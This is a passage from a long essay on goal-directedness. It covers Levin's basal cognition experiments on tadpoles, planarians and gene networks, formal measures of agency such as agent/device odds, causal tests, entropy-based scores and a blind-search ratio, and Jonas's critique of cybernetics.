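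This is strong evidence that the cells influence one another, but it doesn't show that they have a goal. In a cooling piece of iron, the atoms in each region also line up in a common direction that depends partly on chance. The leg is better evidence of a goal, because its growth depends on how much is missing.

### How far a goal reaches

Levin compares systems as different as a cell and a person by the distance, in space and time, over which each can measure, model and try to affect events. He plots time on one axis and space on the other, with the system at the centre, and calls the region that the system's goals can cover its cognitive light cone. The name comes from the diagrams physicists use to show which events a signal travelling at the speed of light could reach.

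| | Memory | Anticipation | Reach in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Minimal | Very short | Its immediate surroundings |
| Dog | Considerable | Limited, and probably not as far as two weeks ahead | Its own neighbourhood, but not events several miles away |
| Person | About a hundred years | Decades | Sometimes the whole planet or beyond |

These measurements don't always produce a ranking. One animal might remember for longer while another acts over a wider area, and the diagram doesn't show which is more advanced. Levin accepts this and describes the degree of cognition as shorthand for the shape and size of a system's abilities, not as a single number.

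The distances are harder to interpret. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* specifies that they show the size of the goals a system can represent and work towards, not how far it can sense. An Arctic tern flies from one end of the earth to the other every year. Its cone would be far larger than a dog's if it represents its destination as a goal, but it may just keep to a compass direction, and we may not be able to tell which from its path. The robber fly's flights raised the same problem about prediction.

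Levin uses the light cone to explain cancer. In his view, a cancer cell has lost electrical contact with its neighbours, so its goals shrink from the upkeep of an organ to its own growth. Disturbing this communication should therefore cause cancerous behaviour without any genetic damage, and restoring it should prevent tumours. He cites experiments that support both predictions. When researchers reduced the voltage across the membranes of one group of cells in genetically normal tadpoles, the animals' pigment cells began to spread like a melanoma. Increasing the voltage instead prevented human cancer genes from causing tumours.

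These results support the claim that electrical signals restrain cell growth. Levin presents this claim as a consequence of his view about goals, but a biologist could make it without mentioning them.

Levin's claim that the cancer cell's goals also shrink in time is less convincing. He says that normal cells have a horizon of decades because they help to maintain a body for up to a hundred years, while a cancer may kill its host within a year. But a thermostat that works for fifty years only corrects the present temperature again and again, and has no goal fifty years away. Levin measures the horizons of the dog and the person by how far ahead they can anticipate, but he measures the cells' horizon by how long their work goes on.

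### Which kind of influence works

The 2022 framework also ranks systems by the best way to change what they do. Levin calls this the axis of persuadability. De Vries lists its four main steps in the bachelor's thesis *Exploring the TAME Framework*. We have to alter the parts of some systems, such as a mechanical clock. In others, such as a thermostat, we can change the set point without altering the parts. We can train animals with rewards and punishments, and persuade people with reasons.

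At each step, the experimenter needs to know less about the system's internal workings. Levin's example is a pigeon that has to distinguish videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. To get a pigeon to do this by controlling its neurons, an experimenter would have to find the neurons that encode the image, interpret their activity, and then stimulate the neurons that make the bird walk to a button and peck it. A trainer can get the same result by rewarding the bird with food, without knowing anything about its brain. Levin therefore compares methods by how much prediction and control each gives for the effort and knowledge it requires.

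Levin's axis is a more practical version of Dennett's intentional stance, and like Dennett's it depends partly on the observer. Biologists could once alter a flatworm's regrowth only by cutting the worm or interfering with its genes. When they learned to do it by changing the worm's voltage pattern, the worm moved up the axis, although the worm itself hadn't changed. Levin accepts that every placement is provisional and reflects something about the experimenter as well as the system.

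The axis also measures something different from independence. A flatworm whose set point can be changed by an experimenter is more like a car's cruise control than the car's driver, even if nobody designed the worm to be adjustable.

### Tadpoles with displaced faces

As a tadpole turns into a frog, its eyes, nostrils and jaws move to new positions. Levin thought these movements might be flexible. If each organ always moved the same distance in the same direction, one that started in the wrong place would also finish in the wrong place. In *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012) studied this in tadpoles of the African clawed frog. They disabled a pump that moves hydrogen ions across cell membranes, which altered the cells' voltage and acidity and the activity of some genes. The tadpoles developed a wide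 range of facial defects, some of which later disappeared.

According to Levin, these animals tend to become largely normal frogs. Their organs move along unusual paths, sometimes go too far and come back a little, and stop when they reach the right places. The 1943 essay would lead us to expect such overshooting from a system that corrects its errors.

Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, tested whether tadpoles could also correct defects with other causes. They exposed one group of embryos to thioridazine, which blocks dopamine receptors, another to ethanol, and a third to ICI 118,551, which acts on adrenaline receptors. In a fourth group, they interfered with a gene that cartilage needs to form. They then compared the tadpoles' faces at stages 45 and 49, both before metamorphosis.

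| Treatment | Malformed cartilage at stage 45 | Malformed cartilage at stage 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine | More than 60% severe | 13% severe |
| Ethanol | 24% severe | 12% severe |
| Interference with cartilage formation | About 80% noticeable | 43% noticeable |
| ICI 118,551 | 90–98% severe | 90–98% severe |

In the thioridazine group, the angle between the nostrils and the midline of the head was more than 10 degrees off at stage 45 and less than 3 degrees off at stage 49. If the nostrils had only gone through the same changes as a normal tadpole's, the error would have stayed at about 10 degrees. Untreated tadpoles also became more alike over the same period, which suggests that the process corrects small natural variations too.

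Pinet and colleagues concluded that tadpoles can correct "some, but not all" facial malformations. They attributed the failures after exposure to ICI 118,551 to missing cartilage, because tadpoles at this age seem able to reshape cartilage but not replace it. If so, the system had lost part of its means of correction, like a thermostat whose furnace has broken.

Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, found failures that are harder to explain in this way. They compared thioridazine with the antiparasitic drug ivermectin. Both left the embryos with misshapen faces, but the defects caused by ivermectin persisted or got worse, even though the pieces of cartilage were present. One piece, the ceratohyal, was bent to a similar degree in both groups at stage 45. By stage 49 its angle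 was back to normal in the thioridazine group and further from normal in the ivermectin group. These measurements came from 24 to 30 animals per group, apparently in a single run of the experiment.

The size of an error therefore doesn't determine whether the tadpole will correct it. Control theory suggests several possible faults: the tissue may not detect the error, its set point may have changed, or it may be unable to act. Jones and colleagues favour a failure to recognise the defect or to start correcting it, partly because earlier work showed that ivermectin-treated animals can grow extra nerves after surgery. But the two drugs may have damaged different kinds of cell, and listing the possible faults doesn't show which one occurred.

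It also isn't clear that the tadpole has a single goal for its whole face. Pinet and colleagues saw animals in which one eye recovered its shape and the other didn't. In the thioridazine group, Jones and colleagues found a muscle that returned towards its normal length even though the cartilage beneath it hadn't fully recovered. Several smaller loops, each correcting its own part, would explain these results more easily than one loop that compares the whole face with a target.

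The goal-directed description, unlike a molecular one, led Levin's group to displace the organs and test whether they would recover. A fixed programme of movements would have given the opposite result. The description didn't predict which defects would persist, and the details of the mechanism came from ordinary molecular work. Pinet and colleagues ruled out thyroid hormone, which controls metamorphosis, because blocking its production didn't stop the correction. They found more activity in a gene for the hormone prolactin and in two genes for enzymes that break down the material between cells.

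They then gave tadpoles pergolide, a drug that mimics dopamine and should reduce prolactin. In the thioridazine group, the nostrils no longer moved back into place, although the eyes still recovered their shape. Pergolide also shifted the nostrils of tadpoles whose faces had been normal, as we would expect if one process both maintains a normal face and repairs an abnormal one. The case for prolactin remains incomplete, because thioridazine raises prolactin. The two enzyme genes also became more active in the ICI 118,551 group, which didn't recover.

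A tadpole has a brain, so its facial repair isn't a clear example of what tissue does without one. Ivermectin left the tadpoles with too few nerves in the face, and thioridazine left them with too many. Jones and colleagues therefore suspect that nerves help to direct the repair. The evidence is only correlational so far, and faces in the ivermectin group stayed deformed although some nerves grew back. If they are right, the best-known example of problem solving by ordinary tissue depends partly on the nervous system.

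### Worms with two heads

Planarians are small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. A piece of tail, which has no brain, grows a head at the right end and adjusts its proportions until it is a complete small worm. Levin asked whether the cells store a target shape that an experimenter could change without changing the worm's genes. Such a target would put regrowth at the level of the thermostat on his axis rather than the clock.

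Ion channels produce a steady pattern of voltages across the worm's tissue, and gap junctions spread it from cell to cell. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* reports that interfering with either the channels or the junctions produced worms with no head, one head or two heads, and some with heads shaped like those of other species. When experimenters then cut up worms with an abnormal number of heads and didn't treat them again, the pieces kept regrowing the abnormal number, although their genes were normal.

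Someone who thought that the genes alone determined the number of heads would not have expected this, since the genes were the same before and after. A biologist who studied the voltages might have. In many circuits, positive feedback creates two stable states. Suppose that x measures the state of such a circuit and changes at the rate

dx/dt = x − x³.

Left alone, x stays at −1 or at 1. If a disturbance moves it from −1 to −0.2, it returns to −1, but if the disturbance moves it to 0.2, it continues to 1 and stays there after the disturbance ends. A brief treatment can thus have a permanent effect without changing the equation. Levin himself points out that circuits of ion channels can easily store a state in this way.

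A marble in a bowl with two hollows also behaves like this, so the lasting change doesn't by itself prove that the worm has a goal. The regrowth after each cut is better evidence, because the cells have to build different parts depending on where the cut falls. In this case the goal-directed description led to a useful prediction, that a temporary treatment could reset the outcome of later repairs. The prediction went beyond what the genes implied, but a good enough model of the voltages could have produced it too.

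In another experiment, researchers put planarians in barium, which blocks potassium channels. Their heads burst, but the worms soon regrew heads that could tolerate the barium, and the activity of relatively few genes had changed. Levin stresses that planarians never encounter barium in nature, and that their cells don't turn over fast enough for natural selection among them to have produced this tolerance.

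The kind of trial and error that Ashby built into the homeostat couldn't have found it either. A worm with 20,000 genes that had to change the activity of exactly ten of them would have about 3 × 10³⁶ possible sets to try. Levin suggests that the cells may respond to barium as they would to some familiar cause of over-excitement, which would greatly reduce the search. Others could test this by exposing worms to a different chemical that over-excites the same cells, which should change the activity of many of the same genes. If it did, a molecular biologist could reasonably say that the worm had used an existing stress response, and Levin could say, without contradicting this, that it had generalised from one problem to another.

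### Training a network of genes

Genes form networks by affecting one another through the proteins they produce. Biologists who want to change how such a network behaves usually try to alter its genes or the connections between them. Levin proposes training it like an animal, with a series of stimuli. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* reports that researchers analysed models of real gene networks and found that the models could learn associations, show several other kinds of learning, complete partial patterns and generalise.

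A network can learn an association without changing its connections. In an invented example, gene R responds to drug A, but responds to drug B only if gene M is on. Gene M switches on when A and B are present together, and then keeps itself on.

| Stage | Drugs present | Gene M | Gene R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | B | Off | Off |
| Before training | A | Off | On |
| Training | A and B | On | On |
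| After training | B | On | On |

At first, drug B has no effect on R. After one pairing with drug A, B has the same effect as A, much as Pavlov's dogs began to salivate at a signal that had come before their food. Giving A alone repeatedly wouldn't cause this change, because M would stay off. An experimenter should test A alone, since a network that merely became more sensitive after any dose of A might appear to have learned the association.

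The equations of such a model already imply everything it will do, so calling its behaviour "learning" adds no predictions. But it can help a researcher choose which experiments to try. With two drugs, there are four possible treatments at each step (neither, A, B or both), and so more than a million possible sequences of ten steps. A biologist with a complete molecular description might never think to pair the drugs, but anyone who knows how psychologists train animals would try it early on.

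Levin hopes doctors could use such methods to time doses so that a drug keeps its effect. The results he cites for gene networks come from models, and living cells may behave less simply. The results also concern learning rather than goals. Nothing in the invented network holds a quantity at a set point, so the example supports the comparison with animals but doesn't show that the network has a goal.

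### Does "cognition" still exclude anything?

Critics can object that basal cognition uses the word "cognition" so broadly that it applies to nearly everything. Levin defines cognition as the computations between perception and action. He calls simple regulating circuits the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity and says that a minimal kind of goal-directedness exists throughout physics. Nagel's objection about the marble in its bowl applies here, that such a broad concept of goals would be superfluous.

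Levin replies that the description is worth using when it helps with prediction and control. A thermos flask keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold, but there is no reason to say that it knows which to do, because that wouldn't predict its behaviour any better than thermodynamics does. But Newton's laws alone aren't enough to predict which way a live mouse at the top of a hill will run.

This gives a clear reason to exclude the flask. With cells, the answer depends on which other description we compare against. The idea of a set point explains the two-headed worms better than their genes do, but perhaps no better than a model of their voltages would. So a critic and a supporter can both accept Levin's standard and still disagree about the worms.

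De Vries criticises the argument from gradual change. There are many stages between a clean-shaven face and a long beard, but the two are still different. Similarly, a continuous series between a cell and a person doesn't show that "cognitive" and "non-cognitive" are useless categories, or that the cell has a little of everything the person has. We could add that flight evolved gradually, with no first flying child of flightless parents, yet earthworms don't fly even slightly. De Vries suggests that Levin could answer with hybrids of living tissue and machinery, in which nobody can say where one kind of cognition stops and the other begins, but that only shows again that the boundary is vague.

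The argument from evolution gives us a reason to look for simple forms of memory and prediction in cells, but we need experiments to show whether cells have them. Levin's own view that experiments must determine a system's place on the continuum seems to imply this.

A more specific objection is that "basal cognition" is just a new name for homeostasis. Physiologists have long known that cells keep their salt content within limits, and calling this cognition may add nothing to what they knew. Levin answers that we should judge a metaphor by whether it leads to new research and improves prediction and control compared with the alternatives.

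By that standard, the objection is strongest for the regrowth of bodies. The ideas of "set point", "error" and "correction", which engineers used in the 1940s, suggested the experiments on tadpoles and planarians. Levin's further claims about selves and stress spreading between cells contributed little to the successful predictions. The objection is weaker for gene networks, because homeostasis alone wouldn't have suggested trying to train them.

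Many scientists also follow the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's rule that we shouldn't explain behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough. Levin thinks this guards against only one kind of mistake. Someone who refuses to consider that a network can learn will never try to train it and may miss a treatment. In 2019 he considered excessive anthropomorphism an equally bad mistake, but in 2022 he dismissed wrongly attributing human-level cognition to simpler systems as rare and trivial. The earlier position is more balanced, because a biologist who says that tissue "knows" what a face should look like may stop looking for the signals that make one defect recover and another get worse.

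Nearly all the tadpole experiments come from Tufts University, where Levin also works, so confirmation from other laboratories would be valuable. Jones and colleagues plan to alter nerve activity in tadpoles that normally recover from their defects. If the defects then persist even though the tissue can still grow and change shape, the nerves probably help to detect the error or start the correction. Levin's theory allows for that result, but also for repair without the nerves.

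## Can degrees of goal-directedness be measured?

Levin ranks systems by degree but gives no formula for placing a system on his continuum. Other researchers have proposed formulas for agency or goal-directedness, mostly inspired by Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Each formula compares the system with a baseline, such as a simple reflex, random choice or a blind search, and the result depends heavily on which baseline is used.

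### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) describe the same system in two ways. A device description specifies how the system responds to each input. An agent description specifies a goal and assumes that the system tends to do whatever best achieves it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the agent description "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple.

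To choose between describing a system as an agent and describing it as a device, an observer works out how probable each kind of description makes the system's behaviour. If he starts with no preference, and the behaviour has a probability of 9 in 10,000 on the agent descriptions and 1 in 10,000 on the device descriptions, the odds are 9 to 1 that the system is an agent.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, the triangle's next move could depend only on its last move and the contents of the cell ahead. In the agent descriptions, its goal was to reach one of the balloons, and it could make mistakes. The reported figures imply roughly the following odds.

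| What the triangle did | Odds |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Over 10 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 12 to 1 for a device |

The odds measure how confident the observer can be, not how strongly the system is directed toward its goal. The roundabout trip gets much higher odds than the direct one, partly because its balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions. The random walk is probably classified as a device only because the method has no third category. Neither description predicted the walk better than giving each of the four moves an equal chance.

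The verdict also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The odds were about a trillion to one in favour of a device if the observer assumed that agents never change their goals, but about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent if he allowed for an occasional change.

The result also depends on how much the observer can compute. If he counts every possible computer program as a device, however long it takes to run, then one of those devices can work out the best moves for any goal. Any agent can therefore be described as a device in little more than the length of that program plus the goal. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising slow programs to avoid this. But their method doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. They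 suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal's description twice. This is reasonable, but a different penalty could give a different verdict.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticises methods that look only at what a system actually does, including the one in *Agents and Devices*. Its counterexample is a rock that blocks a pipe perfectly because it happens to be the right size. The paper proposes asking whether a system would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. The rock wouldn't be bigger if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

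Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. There is cheese on the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise on the left. The mouse can go either way, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips in the opposite direction. If it sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it sets off to the left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three quarters of the time. The two chances change places. A mouse that wants the cheese, and has had enough trials to learn about the ice, should now set off to the left. If it does, it passes the test.

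The same method can distinguish a goal from a means to it. DeepMind (2022) explains that if the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to changes in the ice. This would show that it cared about its position only because of the cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold, making the room colder. But the designers would have wired the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Similarly, they count the process of training a program by rewards as an agent, but generally not the finished program, which no longer adapts. Orseau and colleagues would classify some finished programs differently. They see a strong case for describing the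 network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo in terms of goals, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of the network's settings.

Ashby's homeostat does better than the thermostat on this test because it found new settings after he reversed its connections. In Dennett's example, foxes whose genes make them walk on thin ice would each fail, but their lineage would pass, given enough generations. The result therefore depends on how much of a system's history the observer includes and how long the observer gives it to adapt.

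### Goal-directedness in bits

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the causal test only separates agents from non-agents and requires a researcher to label by hand which variables stand for events and which for the rules behind them. They propose a measure of degree, maximum entropy goal-directedness, which is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

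The researcher first writes down a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. She then needs to know what a less than perfect pursuer of that goal would do. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues assume the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as not to build in any other assumptions. In a single decision, this makes the probability of each option proportional to

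exp(β × value of the option),

where β measures how reliably the system chooses well. If β is 0, it chooses at random, and as β grows, it almost always takes the best option. The researcher uses whichever β best predicts the system's behaviour.

Take a mouse that can go towards the cheese or away from it. If it goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.9, whereas random choice gives it 0.5. Each time the mouse goes towards the cheese, the prediction gains log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, over random choice. Each time it goes away, the prediction loses 2.32 bits. The average is

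0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits.

For a proportion p of good choices, the general formula is

score = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in bits per decision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 0% | 1 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because the two behaviours are equally unlikely to occur by chance. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who objects to this can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

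With more than two options, the score also depends on which mistakes the system makes. Suppose a maze has three arms containing two, one and no pieces of cheese. A mouse that visits them in the proportions 4:2:1 scores 0.21 bits. A mouse that visits them in the proportions 4:1:2 finds the best arm just as often but scores only 0.09 bits, because its mistakes look less like those of an animal that wants cheese.

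If the researcher doesn't know the goal, she can search a set of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. A function that assigns every outcome the same utility is consistent with any behaviour, but it scores 0 because it predicts only random choice.

The score doesn't show how sophisticated a system is. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between on and off gets the maximum of 1 bit per decision, which is more than the mouse that chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time. The formula doesn't exclude a marble in a bowl either, since the marble always chooses correctly if we treat "left or right" as its decision and the bottom of the bowl as its goal. Orseau and colleagues could answer that the marble is at least as easy to describe as a device, but MacDermott and colleagues can't, because they compare the goal only with chance.

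### Missing cheese and rival mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider the case where the maze contains no cheese. Nothing the mouse does can then affect whether it gets cheese, so it scores 0 even if it searches every corner. They point out that this score doesn't show that the mouse isn't looking for cheese, because no behaviour could have scored higher. Scheffler raised the same problem in 1959 with his example of a cat at an empty mousehole.

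One answer is to test the mouse in mazes that do contain cheese, but then a clumsy mouse may score badly however much it wants the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that would help. The experimenter measures what the system can do, works out the best result it could achieve with those abilities, and compares its actual behaviour with that result. A patient with purpose tremor would not then seem indifferent to his glass of water just because he spills it.

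It is also unclear how specific a goal should be. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any piece of cheese, or just something to eat. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that, for realistic goals, someone would have to define each possibility so precisely that the definitions might be useless outside a toy example.

They then add a second mouse. If the two compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To tell which, we have to consider what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. The simpler measure avoids this by treating one animal as the only decision-maker.

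Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that the scores measure only how well a formal model fits a system. The second claim seems right, but it doesn't make the scores subjective, because two researchers who agree on the maze, the options and the utility function will calculate the same score from the same behaviour. They may still lack a good reason to prefer their model to another.

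Examining the system's inside might supply such a reason. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard think this avoids some of the problems of defining goals but not the problem of how specific a goal is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines internal and behavioural evidence. It compares the actions of a language model agent with the best possible ones, tests whether the agent still copes when its surroundings and goals change, and looks for relevant information in its internal representations.

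### How much better than a blind search?

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a measure for systems without brains. They compare the cost of reaching a goal by blind search with the system's own cost, usually in time:

K = log₁₀(cost of blind search / cost to the system).

A K of 0 means the system does no better than chance, and each extra unit means it is ten times more efficient.

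Chis-Ciure and Levin's first example is an amoeba that has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length, to reach food. It takes about 100 seconds when it follows a chemical signal. They estimate from measurements of how amoebae wander without a signal that random movement would take between 15,000 and 20,000 seconds, which puts K between 2.18 and 2.30. They mention another common formula for random movement that halves the estimated time but lowers K only slightly, to between 1.88 and 2.00.

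The second example is a planarian that takes 37 days to regrow a head able to tolerate barium. About 2,700 of its gene transcripts change their activity. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance depends on finding the right ten, which gives 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. They assume a search in which 100,000 stem cells each try a new combination every 30 hours. Trying every combination would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, whereas the worm takes 3.2 × 10⁶, so K is about 21.

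They call this a very conservative estimate, but the number ten is an assumption. Repeating their calculation with smaller numbers gives very different results.

| Genes that have to change together | K |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 21 |

With two genes, the worm would hardly do better than blind search. The calculation also assumes that a combination is useless until every gene in it is right. If each correct change helped a little on its own, the stem cells could test all 2,700 genes separately in a single 30-hour cycle. That would be faster than the worm, and K would be about −1.5.

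"Blind search" can mean several things. *On Drift Induced by Local Transition Asymmetry in Combinatorial State Spaces* (2026) compares drawing a new set of items each time with changing one item at a time. Five genes, for example, make 10 possible pairs. On average, drawing pairs at random finds the right one after 10 tries, while randomly swapping one gene at a time takes 9 tries from a pair that already contains one of the right genes and 10.5 from a pair that contains neither. The difference is small in this example, but Chis-Ciure and Levin define their baseline as a random walk and then, for the worm, calculate the time for a different kind of search, one that tries every combination once.

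K doesn't rule out the marble either. Suppose the marble starts at the rim of the bowl, 50 steps from the bottom. A random walk along the same line, with the rim as a barrier, takes 50², or 2,500, steps on average to reach the bottom. The marble takes 50, so its K is 1.7, not much less than the amoeba's. A high K shows that a system doesn't search blindly, but gravity or an existing stress response could be the reason.

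Chis-Ciure and Levin admit that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search that the researcher chooses for comparison. They see an advantage in this, because researchers have to state their assumptions. A critic can then check the worm's figure, but the worm's 21 still isn't comparable with the amoeba's 2, because the worm searches through combinations of genes and the amoeba searches along a stretch of ground.

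### Agency and frames of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that measuring agency always requires choices of this kind. They take four conditions for agency, largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his colleagues, and argue that each depends on a choice the observer must make first. Together, these choices make up a frame of reference.

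| Condition | What the observer has to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system is distinct from its surroundings | Where its boundary is | A person's walking stick can count as part of the person or not |
| It is the source of its actions | Which variables to use in a causal model | The same system may count as an agent with one set of variables and not with another |
| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees could have exactly that as its goal |
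| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule never changes |

The fourth row describes the ambiguity that Di Paolo found in the homeostat.

Applying all four methods to one thermostat shows how much these choices matter. For the last row, we assume the thermostat must warm a room from 17 to 20 degrees, one degree at a time, and that blind search means switching on or off at random.

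| Method | Result for the thermostat | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Borderline | Making the list of possible goals longer or shorter |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent | Including its designers, which makes it part of an agent |
| MacDermott and colleagues | 1 bit per decision, the maximum | Taking saving fuel as its goal, which gives 0 if the heating is on half the time |
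| Chis-Ciure and Levin | K of 0.5 if the room can't fall below 17 degrees | Letting the room fall as low as 10 degrees, which gives a K of 1.2 |

A single ranking of all systems would need one frame that suits them all. It would also need a choice between scores in bits and scores as percentages of the maximum, because the two can give opposite orders even with the same formula. Suppose a rat picks the right one of four doors 90 per cent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the others. It scores 1.37 bits per decision on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, more than the thermostat's 1 bit. But the maximum for four doors is 2 bits, so the rat achieves 69 per cent of its maximum and the thermostat 100 per cent.

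Abel and colleagues call the observer's choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. An experimenter can check whether the broken thermostat resists a change in the room's temperature. If it doesn't, the experimenter can reject the claim that its goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, as Dennett would, but leave open which principle to use. They present their argument as philosophical, without a formal proof.

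The comparison with physics is useful but limited. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track. Both are objective, and physicists have a rule for converting one into the other. Nobody has a similar rule for converting a K into bits per decision, or one observer's K into another's, so comparisons are safest between systems in the same frame, such as two mice in the same maze.

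Two other proposals from 2026 also try to rank agency. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* divides agency into levels and notes that researchers may disagree about which level is high enough. It favours theories that explain how a system initiates its own actions over those that depend on whether an observer finds it useful to attribute goals to the system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* makes a more limited claim, since a necessary condition can rule systems out but can't show that any system is an agent.

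*A Matter of Time* (2026) distinguishes four conditions for living systems: rebuilding the structures that keep the system going, acting to stay viable, anticipating and adjusting its dealings with the surroundings, and changing what counts as viable. It arranges forms of organisation in a partial order rather than on a single scale. One form ranks below another if removing certain relations from the higher one produces the lower. If each form has something the other lacks, neither ranks higher. If we ordered systems by their abilities in the same way, neither a bacterium nor a chess program would rank above the other, because the bacterium rebuilds itself and the program looks ahead.

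## What is lost when bodies and needs are left out?

The 1943 tree has no branch for whether a system rebuilds itself, as a bacterium does and a chess program doesn't. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought this difference mattered more than any the tree recorded. In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), he argued that Rosenblueth and colleagues had confused serving a purpose with having one.

Jonas left engineers to judge cybernetics as engineering. Sachs explains in *Naturalized Teleology* that Jonas was disputing the claim that feedback and information explain animals, and even thought, in exactly the same sense as they explain guided missiles. Jonas conceded that, if true, this would be the first unified account of matter and mind since Aristotle's.

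### Is death the goal of life?

Jonas objected that if a goal is just the final condition in which a motion ends, death is the goal of life.

This is a fair objection to the general definition of purpose. Rosenblueth and colleagues could reply that death isn't a correlation with another object, but Taylor had already shown that the word "correlation" excludes little. Even a dead cat is correlated with the door in the sense that it lies at a definite distance from it.

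The objection doesn't work against the definition that requires negative feedback. If death were a cat's goal under that definition, the cat would correct any departure from it. A starving cat would therefore resist being fed, since food moves it further from death, just as an air conditioner set to 12 degrees resists a rise in temperature, but in fact the cat eats. Its responses to such disturbances suggest that it controls things like its body temperature and food supply, and that it dies when control fails.

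Pacific salmon are a harder case because they die soon after spawning, almost as if on schedule. O. H. Robertson reported in 1961 that kokanee salmon castrated before maturity could live about twice as long as usual. The castrated fish did nothing to bring their deaths back to the normal date, so death seems to be a consequence of breeding rather than a state the salmon regulate.

### The pilot and his commander

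Jonas also asks us to imagine a man steering a torpedo. The purpose of hitting the ship belongs to the man, and the torpedo is his instrument. If engineers replace him with a regulator that connects sensors to the rudder, Jonas sees no reason why the regulator, which is just another part, or the torpedo as a whole should gain a purpose of its own. The torpedo still serves the purpose of whoever uses it.

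A commander chose the pilot's target. The pilot may want to do his duty or win a medal, and he may not care about this particular ship. We can't tell from the torpedo's path whose purpose it serves.

This argument applies to both definitions. The general one requires only that an observer may interpret behaviour as directed to a goal, and doesn't specify whose goal it is. Adding feedback doesn't settle that question, because a homing torpedo has feedback and is the case in dispute. Jonas could agree with Rosenblueth and Wiener that replacing the driver of their pursuing car with a mechanism makes no difference to an analysis of its behaviour. He could then reply that this is why such an analysis can't establish who has the purpose.

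The example of the commander, however, also weakens Jonas's argument. The commander uses the pilot as the pilot uses the torpedo, yet the pilot has purposes of his own. Something can therefore serve someone else's purpose and still have its own, so Jonas needs another reason to say that the torpedo has none.

Part of that reason might come from behaviour. If water starts to fill the cabin, the pilot may turn back, which shows that he controls more than his distance from the ship. But an engineer could add a circuit that turned the torpedo back when it leaked, and Jonas would still deny that the torpedo had anything at stake.

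Nahas relates the dispute to Kant's distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic purpose. A knife gets its purpose from its maker or user, whereas an organism seems to direct itself towards its own growth and survival. Several European philosophers of Jonas's time similarly objected that a goal must come from an agent to whom we can ascribe it. Nahas agrees and concludes that we should explain the functions of artefacts by the agency of organisms, which reverses the cyberneticians' order of explanation.

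### Acting from need

Jonas also argues that living things act because they need something. A feedback machine still exists when it is switched off, but an organism exists only while it keeps taking in matter and energy to renew itself. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom", meaning that an organism is partly independent of its surroundings but can't live without them.

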